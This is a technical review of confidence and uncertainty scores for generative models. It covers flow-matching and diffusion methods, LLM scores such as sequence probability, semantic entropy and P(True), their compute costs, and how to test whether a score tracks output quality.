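De Kruiff and colleagues call their scores calibrated, but they tested only ranking, using AUPRC, which doesn't measure whether a stated probability is right. The label-free scores aren't probabilities. They could easily have checked the logistic regression's probabilities against the observed share of failures, but they report only its AUPRC.

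Some evidence suggests that this kind of noise can give calibrated results elsewhere. In *BLIPs*, Coscia, de Haan and Welling (2025) used variational adaptive dropout in models that predict the forces on atoms. For silica glass, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.032, compared with 0.247 for an ensemble of four. The ensemble was still better at ranking predictions by error, with a Spearman correlation of 0.676 between its variance and the squared error, compared with 0.602 for the noisy model.

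That result doesn't carry over to FMwC. Coscia and colleagues estimated the variance from repeated random runs instead of the layer rule. Also, unlike the forces they predicted, the pixels of a generated digit have no correct values to compare with, so a calibrated score would have to be the probability that the digit is recognizable.

De Kruiff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on text, video or large molecular systems, and that they trained the crystal model only once. They also say they have no theory that connects the variance along a trajectory to the reliability of the finished output. They hope such a theory would show which parts of a run matter most. For now, a user has to find that out from labeled outputs, as the team did with supervised classifiers.

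## Scoring a single generated text

A confidence score is easier to obtain for text, because a language model already computes a probability for every token it generates. A user can score an answer without computing derivatives or doing the retraining that FMwC requires. However, an answer made of likely words can still be false.

### The probability of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability. With its sign reversed, it serves as an uncertainty score:

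$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the answer's length. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues for using the score of the most likely answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that finding this answer exactly would take a long search. In practice, people therefore score the greedy answer, which is built by choosing the most likely token at each step.

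Every token adds to the NLL, so long answers tend to look uncertain. Dividing by $T$ gives the length-normalized score, whose exponential is the perplexity. Normalizing can reverse the ranking of two answers. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has an NLL of 0.67, and a ten-token answer with 0.9 per token has an NLL of 1.05, so the short answer looks more certain. Dividing by length changes these to 0.22 and 0.11, which makes the long answer look more certain. Neither score is right in general, because a long answer has more places for a mistake but also more words that make no claim.

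Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, not just the probability of the chosen token:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that every position counts equally, so hesitation between two phrasings raises the score as much as hesitation between two answers.

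### Wording and meaning

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.50), "It's Paris" (0.45) or "Lyon" (0.05). The entropy over these three strings is

$$-0.50\ln 0.50 - 0.45\ln 0.45 - 0.05\ln 0.05 = 0.86 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The first two strings mean the same thing, so the probabilities of the two meanings are 0.95 and 0.05, and their entropy is 0.20 nats. The model is nearly sure of the meaning, yet its entropy over strings is higher than the 0.69 nats of a model split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon".

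The score of a single answer has a related problem. Both models give "Paris" an NLL of 0.69, because the score doesn't depend on whether the other half of the probability is on a paraphrase or a rival answer.

Semantic entropy estimates the entropy over meanings by sampling:

1. Draw $k$ answers at random from the model. Ten is a common number, and *LProp* (2026) uses it for all three of its sampling-based scores.
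2. With a smaller network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers in group $c$, and compute $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) counts the answers in each group in this way, while *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the shares from the answers' length-normalized probabilities. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups computer programs by what they do when run. Code needs some such grouping because large models often write several different correct programs for the same problem. For that reason, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) concluded that the entropy over 200 sampled answers was not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer.

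Semantic entropy rates the question, not the answer that the user receives. If nine samples are "Paris" and the user gets a tenth that is "Lyon", the wrong answer has the same low score that "Paris" would have had. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, avoid this by comparing the returned answer $y_*$ with each of $M$ samples. They multiply its average dissimilarity to them by a score from its own probabilities:

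$$U(y_*) = \mathrm{NLL}(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - g(y_*, y_i)\right).$$

Another network computes the similarity $g$, which ranges from 0 to 1. Perplexity or token entropy is also used in place of the NLL.

### Sampling is not an ensemble

Sampling several answers looks like running an ensemble, but all the samples come from the same weights. Their spread is the spread of one model's own distribution, while between-model disagreement needs several models. If $p_k$ is the distribution over meanings from model $k$ and $H$ is entropy, a common measure of disagreement among $K$ models is

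$$H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

If two models are certain of opposite answers, sampling from either one gives a semantic entropy of 0, but the disagreement between them is 0.69. If two identical models are each split evenly between two answers, the semantic entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the two kinds of method separately. Training several large language models takes too much compute for most users, so researchers often train several sets of small add-on weights, called low-rank adapters, on one shared model. Models that differ only in their adapters share most of their errors, as with DECU's label embeddings. Another option is a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights. Monte Carlo dropout also works on a language model if its training included dropout. None of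 the comparisons below includes an ensemble or dropout, so they don't show how a single-answer score compares with disagreement between models.

### Logits, hidden states and self-assessment

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion discards information. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 2 and 0.

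Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the discarded part. They describe their score, Logit Magnitude, as the length of the vector of positive logits among the $K$ largest:

$$u_t = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(\ell_t^{(k)}, 0)^2}.$$

This is 12.8 for the logits 10 and 8, and 2 for the logits 2 and 0. An answer's score is the average of its $M$ largest $u_t$, and generation can stop early once no new token has entered the top $M$ for a while.

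A high score counts as high uncertainty, although large logits are usually taken as strong evidence for a token. Zhu and colleagues argue that the reliability of such tokens matters most because they influence the answer most. That influence is a reason to examine the tokens but not to expect them to be wrong, so support for the score has to come from its results. The score failed for the Llama3 models on questions about medical records, which Zhu and colleagues blame on poorly calibrated logits.

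A probe takes as input the model's hidden state $h$, the list of internal values at one token. It is usually a logistic regression, $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, whose parameters $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labeled examples. The labels can mark answers as right or wrong, or semantic entropy as high or low. Semantic entropy labels require repeated sampling during training, but scoring a new answer takes only one run. A probe trained on these labels will tend to reproduce semantic entropy's mistakes, just as a head trained to imitate dropout reproduces dropout's. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tests the hidden state just before the model starts writing and at the second-to-last token.

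A user can also ask the model whether its answer is true. For P(True), a score from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the user puts this question in a new prompt with the original question and the finished answer. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "True". This takes another short run to generate one token. Because the model judges a claim, the score should depend less on whether the answer could be phrased in other ways.

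### One answer against several

The most thorough of these comparisons is in *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). They tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on XSum, where the model summarizes a news article in one sentence. GPT-4.1 judged whether each greedy answer was correct. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the author's averages over the seven models.

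| Score | Extra answers sampled | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.557 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.887 | 0.735 | 0.650 |
| P(True) | 0 | 0.840 | 0.728 | 0.634 |
| Semantic entropy | 2 | 0.784 | 0.730 | not run |
| Semantic entropy | 8 | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Semantic entropy | 16 | 0.862 | 0.786 | not run |
| Clustered self-assessment | 2 | 0.924 | 0.837 | not run |
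| Clustered self-assessment | 8 | 0.932 | 0.841 | 0.759 |

On TriviaQA, the probability of one answer beats semantic entropy, even when semantic entropy uses 16 more answers. On Natural Questions, 16 samples help the five Qwen models by 0.04 to 0.06 but don't help the two Gemma models. The comparison may slightly understate how well semantic entropy works, because Cao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens likelier and the samples more alike. They chose it because earlier work had found similar settings effective.

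Clustered self-assessment, the paper's own method, groups the sampled answers by meaning and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as the last option. It uses the probability that the model gives to the original answer as its score. With no samples, it reduces to P(True). With two samples, it already outperforms every other method in the table, so sampling seems most useful here for giving the model rival answers to consider.

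P(True) ranks TriviaQA answers worse than sequence probability does, but its probabilities are better calibrated. Its Brier score averages 0.156 across the models, compared with 0.201 for sequence probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Paris example suggests that sequence probability scores worse here because a model that is 95% sure of the meaning can give the string a probability of only 0.50.

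Cao and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-32B. A probe trained to predict their own score did about as well on held-out TriviaQA questions as one trained on correctness labels, and much better on Natural Questions.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, found a larger advantage for scoring a single answer. Across five models and three question sets, the NLL of the most likely answer averaged an AUROC of 0.715. Semantic entropy with ten answers averaged 0.618 and scored lower in all 15 combinations. But they generated the ten answers with diverse beam search, which makes the answers differ from one another, and semantic entropy is meant for random samples.

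Their own method, PRO, averaged 0.739 by combining the $K$ likeliest of the ten answers:

$$-\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}.$$

The proof that PRO never exceeds the true entropy requires $K$ different answers, but the paper's worked examples contain repeats. For a question about the sixth US president, "John Quincy Adams" appears three times with probability 0.455 each, followed by "John Adams" with 0.159, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. PRO is 0.40 here, but would be 1.36 if each string were counted once. The low uncertainty for this correct answer comes from its repetition, which means PRO partly measures consistency.

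Vashurin and colleagues tested the combination of probability and consistency on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average quality rises as a user discards the most uncertain outputs. It is 0 for discarding in random order and 1 for a perfect order. The PRR values are averages over the three models for greedy answers.

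| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability × inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

For translation, combining sampling with the probability of the returned text gives a much better confidence score than using that probability alone, but semantic entropy is again no better than the probability.

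Scores that compare several sampled answers can do better than scores computed from a single answer. Ou and colleagues ranked 16 scores by their average over seven metrics, using small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Deg and EigV, which both measure how similar the samples are to one another, ranked highest. Sequence probability ranked third and was the best score from a single answer. On grade-school math problems that Qwen3-1.7B had to answer without writing out its reasoning, nearly all the scores had an AUROC below 0.5, including sequence probability (0.47) and semantic entropy (0.46).

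Zhu and colleagues report that Logit Magnitude reached an AUROC of 0.770 with Qwen3.5-4B on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records. Semantic entropy reached 0.667 with about ten times as many tokens, which implies about ten samples. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than Logit Magnitude, 0.761 compared with 0.750. Stopping early cut the average NewsQA answer from 15.7 tokens to 11.7 and lowered the AUROC by 0.001.

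They also trained a small network to predict the score from the question alone, and it reached 0.717 on NewsQA. Much of what these scores measure must therefore be the difficulty of the question, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

One claimed success for sampling is doubtful. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrongly answered "D" to a multiple-choice question, with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. But if every token has a probability above 0.999, as the paper reports for such answers, three or more of five samples would differ from "D" less than about once in a hundred million tries. The samples probably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature or another prompt, so the two scores don't describe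 the same distribution.

One generation is usually enough to score confidence in a short factual answer, and drawing ten samples to compute semantic entropy may not improve the score. Sampling justifies the extra compute when the user combines it with the answer's own probability or gives the model the alternative answers to judge, and the gain looks largest for translation and summaries.

### Answer length

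Answer length can make a poor confidence score look good. Suppose the reference answer is "Dakota Johnson" and the model returns a correct twelve-word sentence that contains the name. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gives it a precision of 2/12 and a recall of 1, which combine to 0.29. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only above 0.3, so they would count this one as wrong. Its sequence probability is also likely to be low, because it has more tokens. Sequence probability would then appear to have detected an error, when both numbers were low only because the answer was long.

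*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that this happens in practice. The number of tokens or characters in an answer was a competitive uncertainty score when word overlap or embedding similarity determined correctness, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. Cao and colleagues used such a judge, which makes their results more trustworthy in this respect. They found that sequence probability still did well on TriviaQA but fell almost to chance on the longer XSum summaries, while perplexity, which corrects for length, did not.

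Logit Magnitude may also be biased by length, since the largest few values in a long list tend to be higher than those in a short one. Zhu and colleagues don't include token count as a baseline in their main comparison.

### How the model picked its words

The choice between sequence probability and perplexity also depends on decoding, the rule for picking tokens from the probabilities. When Vashurin and colleagues returned the most probable of several random samples instead of the greedy answer, the average PRR of sequence probability for questions fell from 0.45 to 0.39, while perplexity's rose from 0.42 to 0.58.

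Picking the most probable sample favors short texts, which can also make answers less accurate. On the math problems in GSM8K, Llama was right 55% of the time with greedy decoding but 26% when it returned the most probable sample. Picking by length-normalized probability raised this to 43%. Accuracy probably fell because a solution with fewer steps has fewer token probabilities to multiply, so it tends to score higher.

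Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared up to nine decoding methods on three chat models. They recommend contrastive search, which discourages repetition, but its advantage over greedy decoding is tiny. Switching from greedy decoding to contrastive search raised the average PRR of sequence probability from 0.236 to 0.240 for one Llama3 model and from 0.305 to 0.314 for Zephyr. For Llama2, the paper's printed averages are higher for contrastive search, but the individual results average 0.246 for greedy decoding and 0.245 for contrastive search.

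Other methods sharply lowered the PRR on some tasks. With Llama3, beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising ones, cut the PRR for translation from 0.82 to 0.48, with quality measured by COMET. It raised the PRR for summaries from 0.15 to 0.38, with quality measured by ROUGE-L. *TRACE* (2026) classes scores that use all the candidates from a beam search as near-single-pass. SLED, which alters the probabilities to make answers more factual, lowered the PRR on TriviaQA from 0.63 to −0.13 with Llama2, so the more confident answers tended to be worse. A user who needs such a method could run the finished text through the model once more and score it with the unaltered probabilities, though Hashimoto and colleagues didn't test this.

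Even with greedy decoding, sequence probability did worse than random ranking on computer programs for all three models, with PRRs from −0.11 to −0.31. The test has only 164 problems, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a score that works on trivia questions may not work on code.

### The same mistake in every sample

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) document false answers that models give with high certainty, even to questions they can otherwise answer correctly. Such answers appeared whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy or by token probabilities. Mistral models gave more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

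That increase is expected. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, ten samples at temperature 1 will all be wrong 11% of the time. For single-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, so all ten samples are wrong 55% of the time. In those cases the measured semantic entropy is zero, even though the model is the same at both temperatures.

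*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could catch some of these errors, because a model may repeat an answer whose tokens it still rates as fairly unlikely. The product used by Vashurin and colleagues can't catch them, because when all the samples match the answer, the inconsistency is zero and so is the product, however low the probability. If the two scores were added instead, a low probability would still count, but in their tests the sum worked less well overall than the product.

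If a model repeats a false claim across samples and assigns high probability to every token, neither sampling nor token probability reveals the error. A probe trained on correctness labels might still detect it from the hidden state, and a separately trained model might give a different answer. Otherwise the user has to check the claim against an outside source.

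## Counting the cost

The simplest confidence score for a text takes almost no extra computation, but scoring the outputs of a flow or diffusion model always takes extra work. Some methods require that work only once, before the first output, while others require it for every output. Some also need much more memory.

| Method | Extra training | Trajectories per output | Computation per output, relative to plain sampling | Uses a pretrained model unchanged? |
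|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Four more full training runs | 5 | 5 times | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five masks | None if the model trained with dropout | 5 | 5 times | Only if it trained with dropout |
| Generative uncertainty, full | None, but needs a Laplace fit | 6 | 6.8 times | Yes |
| Generative uncertainty, reduced | None, but needs a Laplace fit | 2, one of them shortened | 1.5 times | Yes |
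| BayesDiff | None, but needs a Laplace fit | 1 | 2.2 times | Yes |
| AU | None | 1 | 1.2 times | Yes |
| UA-Flow | Fine-tuning for about a tenth of the original epochs | 1 | 1.3 times | No |
| Flow Matching with Confidence | A full training run with noisy weights | 1 | 1.003 to 3.22 times | No |
| Jacobian formula, 64 probes | None | 1 | 64 derivative computations for each state scored | Yes |

The figures for AU, UA-Flow, BayesDiff and full generative uncertainty are measurements on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

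### Computation per output

Lao Beyer and Karaman counted the arithmetic operations needed to generate and score one image with each method. The table gives their counts in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 128 pixels | ImageNet, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4.04 | 1.11 | 4.60 |
| AU | 5.01 | 1.38 | 5.71 |
| UA-Flow | 5.51 | 1.38 | 5.76 |
| UA-Flow with CLIP features | 5.55 | 2.20 | 8.92 |
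| BayesDiff | 9.20 | 2.48 | 10.26 |
| Generative uncertainty | 24.32 | 7.66 | 31.39 |

Plain sampling takes about 100 network evaluations, so each evaluation uses about 0.046 TFLOPs on the larger ImageNet images. UA-Flow's score takes as much computation as 25 extra evaluations. It computes one derivative at every fourth step, or 12 to 13 in total, so each derivative takes about as much computation as two evaluations. Computing one at every step would double the computation per image. Lao Beyer and Karaman also tried every second and every eighth step, with similar filtering results, so a user could probably halve the overhead to about 13% by using every eighth step.

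The six trajectories account for only 27.6 of the 31.39 TFLOPs that generative uncertainty uses. The ImageNet model generates a compressed version of each image, which a separate decoder has to turn into pixels before CLIP can process it. By the author's calculation, decoding an image and encoding it with CLIP takes about 0.63 TFLOPs. On CIFAR-10, where the model generates pixels directly, the CLIP step takes only about 0.009 TFLOPs. Decoding is therefore also the main reason UA-Flow needs so much more compute with CLIP features on ImageNet.

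Measuring disagreement can take less computation than the usual number of full runs. Jazbec and colleagues tested generative uncertainty with fewer sets of weights and fewer steps on ADM, which takes 50 steps to generate an image. The full version adds five runs of 50 steps, or 250 evaluations. A reduced version adds one run of 25 steps, half as many as generating the image takes. After filtering, the FID was 10.36 with the reduced version and 10.14 with the full one, compared with 11.31 for images chosen at random. The reduced version kept about 80% of the improvement with a tenth of the extra evaluations.

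In the reduced version, the second image is generated with different weights and a different number of steps from the first, and either change could make the two images diverge. A 25-step run with the original weights would be worth testing. If it ranked images equally well, users wouldn't need a Laplace approximation.

### When one pass is expensive

De Kruiff and colleagues report that Flow Matching with Confidence (FMwC) takes 1.003 times the computation of plain sampling on MNIST, 1.08 times on crystals and 3.22 times on the checkerboard. The checkerboard is the only task where a label-free FMwC score matches five runs. Five runs there take about 1.6 times as much computation as FMwC (5/3.22), although counting trajectories would suggest five times as much.

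They explain that the small networks that set the noise add a roughly fixed amount of computation per layer, which matters less in a larger model. But FMwC also carries the variance through every layer, which requires multiplying by a matrix of squared weights as large as the layer's ordinary weight matrix. A run that computes the variance should therefore take at least about twice as much computation as a plain one, however large the network is.

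The checkerboard figure fits this reasoning. One multiplication for the mean and one for each of the two variance terms make 3, and the small networks could account for the other 0.22. The figures for MNIST and crystals are so low that they probably leave out the variance calculation. If they do, an FMwC run with a score takes two to three times as much computation as a plain run on those tasks too, which is still less than five runs.

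The Jacobian formula is a clearer example of a slow single-pass method. In *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, scoring one sample with 64 probes took 9.2 seconds, longer than 500 dropout passes, which took 8.4 seconds. At that rate, five dropout passes would take about 0.08 seconds. The paper nevertheless describes the formula's compute as comparable to a few extra forward passes.

Slow code may account for part of this time. Each probe took as long as eight or nine dropout passes, whereas UA-Flow's derivatives need about as much computation as two evaluations. At two passes per probe, the score would take about 2 seconds, which is still long for a one-step generator that makes an image with a single network evaluation.

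### Preparation and the break-even point

Methods that score each output quickly often need long preparation. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* also timed versions of BayesDiff and UA-Flow on the same hardware. The BayesDiff version needed 3.32 hours to fit the Laplace approximation, and the UA-Flow version needed 15.17 hours to train its variance head. After that, each version took 0.018 seconds per sample.

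If preparation takes $P$ seconds and saves $s$ seconds per sample, it makes up for that time after $P/s$ samples. UA-Flow's preparation takes 54,612 seconds and saves 9.186 seconds per sample compared with the Jacobian formula, so it makes up for that time after about 5,900 samples. BayesDiff's does so after about 1,300. The table gives total hours for different numbers of samples, calculated from the same timings.

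| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian formula, 64 probes | 0.3 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 256 |
| Dropout, 500 passes | 0.2 | 2.3 | 23.2 | 232 |
| BayesDiff version | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| UA-Flow version | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.7 |

The break-even point depends heavily on the number of probes. The formula needs 64 probes to give a clean map of uncertainty across an image, but it may need far fewer to give a single number for ranking. If one probe were enough and the time fell in proportion, scoring would take 0.14 seconds, and UA-Flow would make up for its preparation time only after about 430,000 samples. A user who only wants a ranking should therefore try a few probes before training anything.

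In their own experiments, Lao Beyer and Karaman fine-tuned the whole network rather than training only a head. They fine-tuned for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) after ordinary training, which lasted 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 900 on the smaller ImageNet images. For the larger images, they started from a model that other researchers had released and fine-tuned it for 90 epochs on four GPUs.

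Training four additional networks for an ensemble on the smaller ImageNet images would take 3,600 epochs, 36 times as many as the fine-tuning. FMwC needs one complete training run, which took 2,000 epochs for the crystal model.

De Kruiff and colleagues excluded dropout from the crystal tests because it needs five trajectories per crystal. That reason is not very convincing, since they ran five noisy trajectories per crystal with their own model.

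### Memory

An ensemble's memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks, and de Kruiff and colleagues point out that this can rule out ensembles on small devices. UViT's 500 million weights take about 2 gigabytes at four bytes each, so five networks would take about 10 gigabytes. Loading the networks one at a time saves memory but takes time.

Generative uncertainty changes only UViT's last 18,000 weights, so five extra sets of them take up less than half a megabyte. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra weights.

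A network also needs memory for intermediate values while it runs. FMwC stores a variance with each of these values, and a derivative computation stores a rate of change, so either can roughly double this memory. Running 64 probes at once would multiply it much further, though running them one after another avoids that increase and takes longer.

### More samples instead of a score

A user with a good outside check could instead use the compute for a confidence score to generate more outputs and keep the best one. Scoring one ImageNet image with generative uncertainty takes 31.39 TFLOPs, as much as generating six different images, decoding them all and running each through CLIP.

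Jazbec and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard to beat. On ADM, the realism score gave a better FID than generative uncertainty without any extra trajectories, even though both were used to select 10,000 images from the same 12,000. With the compute needed for full generative uncertainty, the realism score could have been used to select from about 72,000 images.

Keeping only one image in seven might do harm by leaving mostly typical images. Discarding just one in six by realism score lowered recall from 70.7% to 66.3%, compared with 69.6% when generative uncertainty was used instead.

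Outside checks also need data or compute. The realism score needs reference images. Jazbec and colleagues note that trained quality scorers need labeled examples and that large vision-language models take a lot of compute. Their own score needs none of these, but it relies on CLIP.

UA-Flow's score takes so little compute that dropping it would free up enough for only about 25% more images. Discarding images also uses compute. If a user discards half of them, each image kept takes 11.5 TFLOPs, and in Lao Beyer and Karaman's test this lowered the FID from about 23.1 to 20.8. Ordinary guidance toward the requested class takes about 9.2 TFLOPs per image and lowered the FID to 4.48, so turning on guidance is a better first step than adding a filter for a user who wants better images overall. Guidance doesn't identify which of the resulting images are bad, so a score may still be useful afterwards.

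### Choosing a method

When checks are slow, the time spent checking bad outputs matters more than the time spent computing the score. Suppose that generating a crystal takes a minute, a DFT check takes a day, and one crystal in six is good. Without a score, a chemist needs an average of six days of checks to find a good one. Now suppose an ensemble takes five minutes per crystal, and one in five of the crystals in its better-scoring half is good. If the chemist checks only that half, finding a good crystal takes an average of ten generated crystals, or 50 minutes of computing, but one less day of checks. A score that added no computing time but raised the share to only one in 5.5 would save half a day. Slow checks are therefore a reason to look for the most accurate score, even if it takes several runs.

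If a machine-learned energy model could check each crystal in a second, the chemist would find a good one in about six minutes without any confidence score, and running the ensemble would only add time.

Users who can't access the model's weights can't use most of these methods. They can instead generate more outputs and check them with a separate tool. For text, they can use token probabilities if the service returns them, or compare several answers if it doesn't.

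Long preparation is hard to justify for a user who has access to the weights and only a few hundred outputs to score. For photographs, the reduced version of generative uncertainty is a sensible first choice, since it needs only a Laplace fit and an extra half run per image. AU needs no preparation, but the user has to check some examples to learn which end of its ranking contains the bad outputs. The Jacobian formula suits someone who wants a detailed map of a few images and can wait several seconds for each.

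A trained head becomes attractive at tens of thousands of outputs or more, because each score adds so little computation. If the user already has results from checking outputs, the head should learn from those. Training an ensemble makes sense when a bad output is very expensive, no fast outside check exists, and the ensemble has ranked a set of checked outputs clearly better than the scores that need less computation.

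## Testing whether the score tracks output quality

However little a confidence score costs, it is useful only if bad outputs tend to get worse scores than good ones. The late-to-early ratio from Flow Matching with Confidence passed this test on a checkerboard and failed it on crystals, so users should test a score on outputs from their own generator. The test has eight steps:

1. Decide what counts as a good output, and choose a check that doesn't depend on the score or its ingredients.
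2. Fix the seeds, the number of generation steps, the sample size and the share to discard before looking at any results.
3. Generate and score the outputs, then check them all or a random sample. Whoever does the checking shouldn't see the scores.
4. Measure how well the score ranks the outputs, with error bars.
5. Take the same measurements for a random order, simple features such as file size, an external quality scorer, and disagreement between several runs.
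6. Repeat the measurements within each class or length band, and find out how much variety the filter removes.
7. To turn the score into a probability, fit the conversion on some checked outputs and test it on others.
8. Test again on unfamiliar inputs, and again once the score selects or steers outputs.

### Choosing the quality label

The label is the assessment of each output's quality, for example from a DFT calculation or a human rater. Reconstruction error is a poor label for testing endpoint variance, because endpoint variance predicts it almost by definition. A less obvious overlap arises when the score uses CLIP features and the label comes from an image rater built on CLIP. If a sixth finger barely changes the CLIP features, it will barely affect either the score or the label, and the score can appear to track quality despite the error.

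*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* shows that any property influencing both the score and the label biases the AUROC in a consistent direction, so collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Answer length is the best-known example. For images, a rater who marks down cluttered pictures would make any score that responds to clutter appear to track quality.

The label also has to match what the user means by "good". *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) separates realism from faithfulness to the request, because an image can match its request and still look unrealistic. De Kruiff and colleagues' label for handwritten digits covers only faithfulness, so a malformed 7 passes if the classifier still reads it as a 7, and a score that flags it is penalized.

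Labels contain mistakes, which distort the measured AUROC more when bad outputs are rare. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$, in which a true AUROC of $A$ is measured as $A(1-2p)+p$. With 10% of labels wrong, 0.80 is measured as 0.74. By our calculation, however, the formula holds only if good and bad outputs are equally common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the checker mislabels 10% of each kind. The checker marks 140 outputs as bad, 95 of which are good, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.59. Rechecking those 140 outputs would remove most of the error.

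The choice of label can favor one score over another, whereas random mistakes affect all scores alike. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the label after seeing the results. Perplexity was among the top three scores in 12.5% of cases when the label was an average over several language-model judges, and in 44% with the most favorable label. Answer length, which is hardly an uncertainty method, went from 31% to 56%.

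Using a single judge adds noise, even if the judge wasn't chosen to favor a particular result. The measured performance varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved that deviation. The paper recommends computing the AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a user generates 1,000 images, of which 50 are bad, and discards the 100 with the lowest confidence. Of the discarded images, 20 are bad and 80 are good. Precision is 20/100, or 0.20, compared with 0.05 for discarding at random. Recall is 20/50, or 0.40. Among the 900 images that remain, 30 are bad, so the bad share falls from 5.0% to 3.3%.

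The other measures need the full ranking. The table assumes that the order is random within the 100 discarded images and within the 900 kept ones. (All figures for this example are the author's own calculations.)

| Measure | Random order | This score | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among the 100 discarded | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Bad share among the 900 kept | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0% |
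| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation with the label | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |

When 5% of 1,000 images are bad and each image is labeled only good or bad, a Spearman correlation of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.66 describe the same ranking. The correlation looks much worse, but even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.38 because the 950 good images all have the same label. Spearman correlation is better suited to graded quality, such as a crystal's energy.

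Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends heavily on how common bad outputs are. If half the images were bad and the score separated bad images from good ones equally well, the AUROC would still be 0.66, but the AUPRC would be 0.68 instead of 0.13.

The prediction-rejection ratio is calculated from a curve of average quality against the share of outputs kept. Here the share of bad images among those kept falls to 4.2% after 50 discards and 3.3% after 100, then stays there however many more the user discards. This plateau shows that the score can be used to remove some of the worst images but not to identify the best. A chemist who wants the 50 most promising crystals needs a score that works for the most confident outputs, and should measure precision among those.

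### How many outputs to check

The test's accuracy depends more on the number of bad outputs than on the total number of outputs. With 50 bad images, the 95% interval for a recall of 0.40 runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. Narrowing it to 0.35–0.45 would take about 370 bad images, or 7,400 images in all if 5% are bad.

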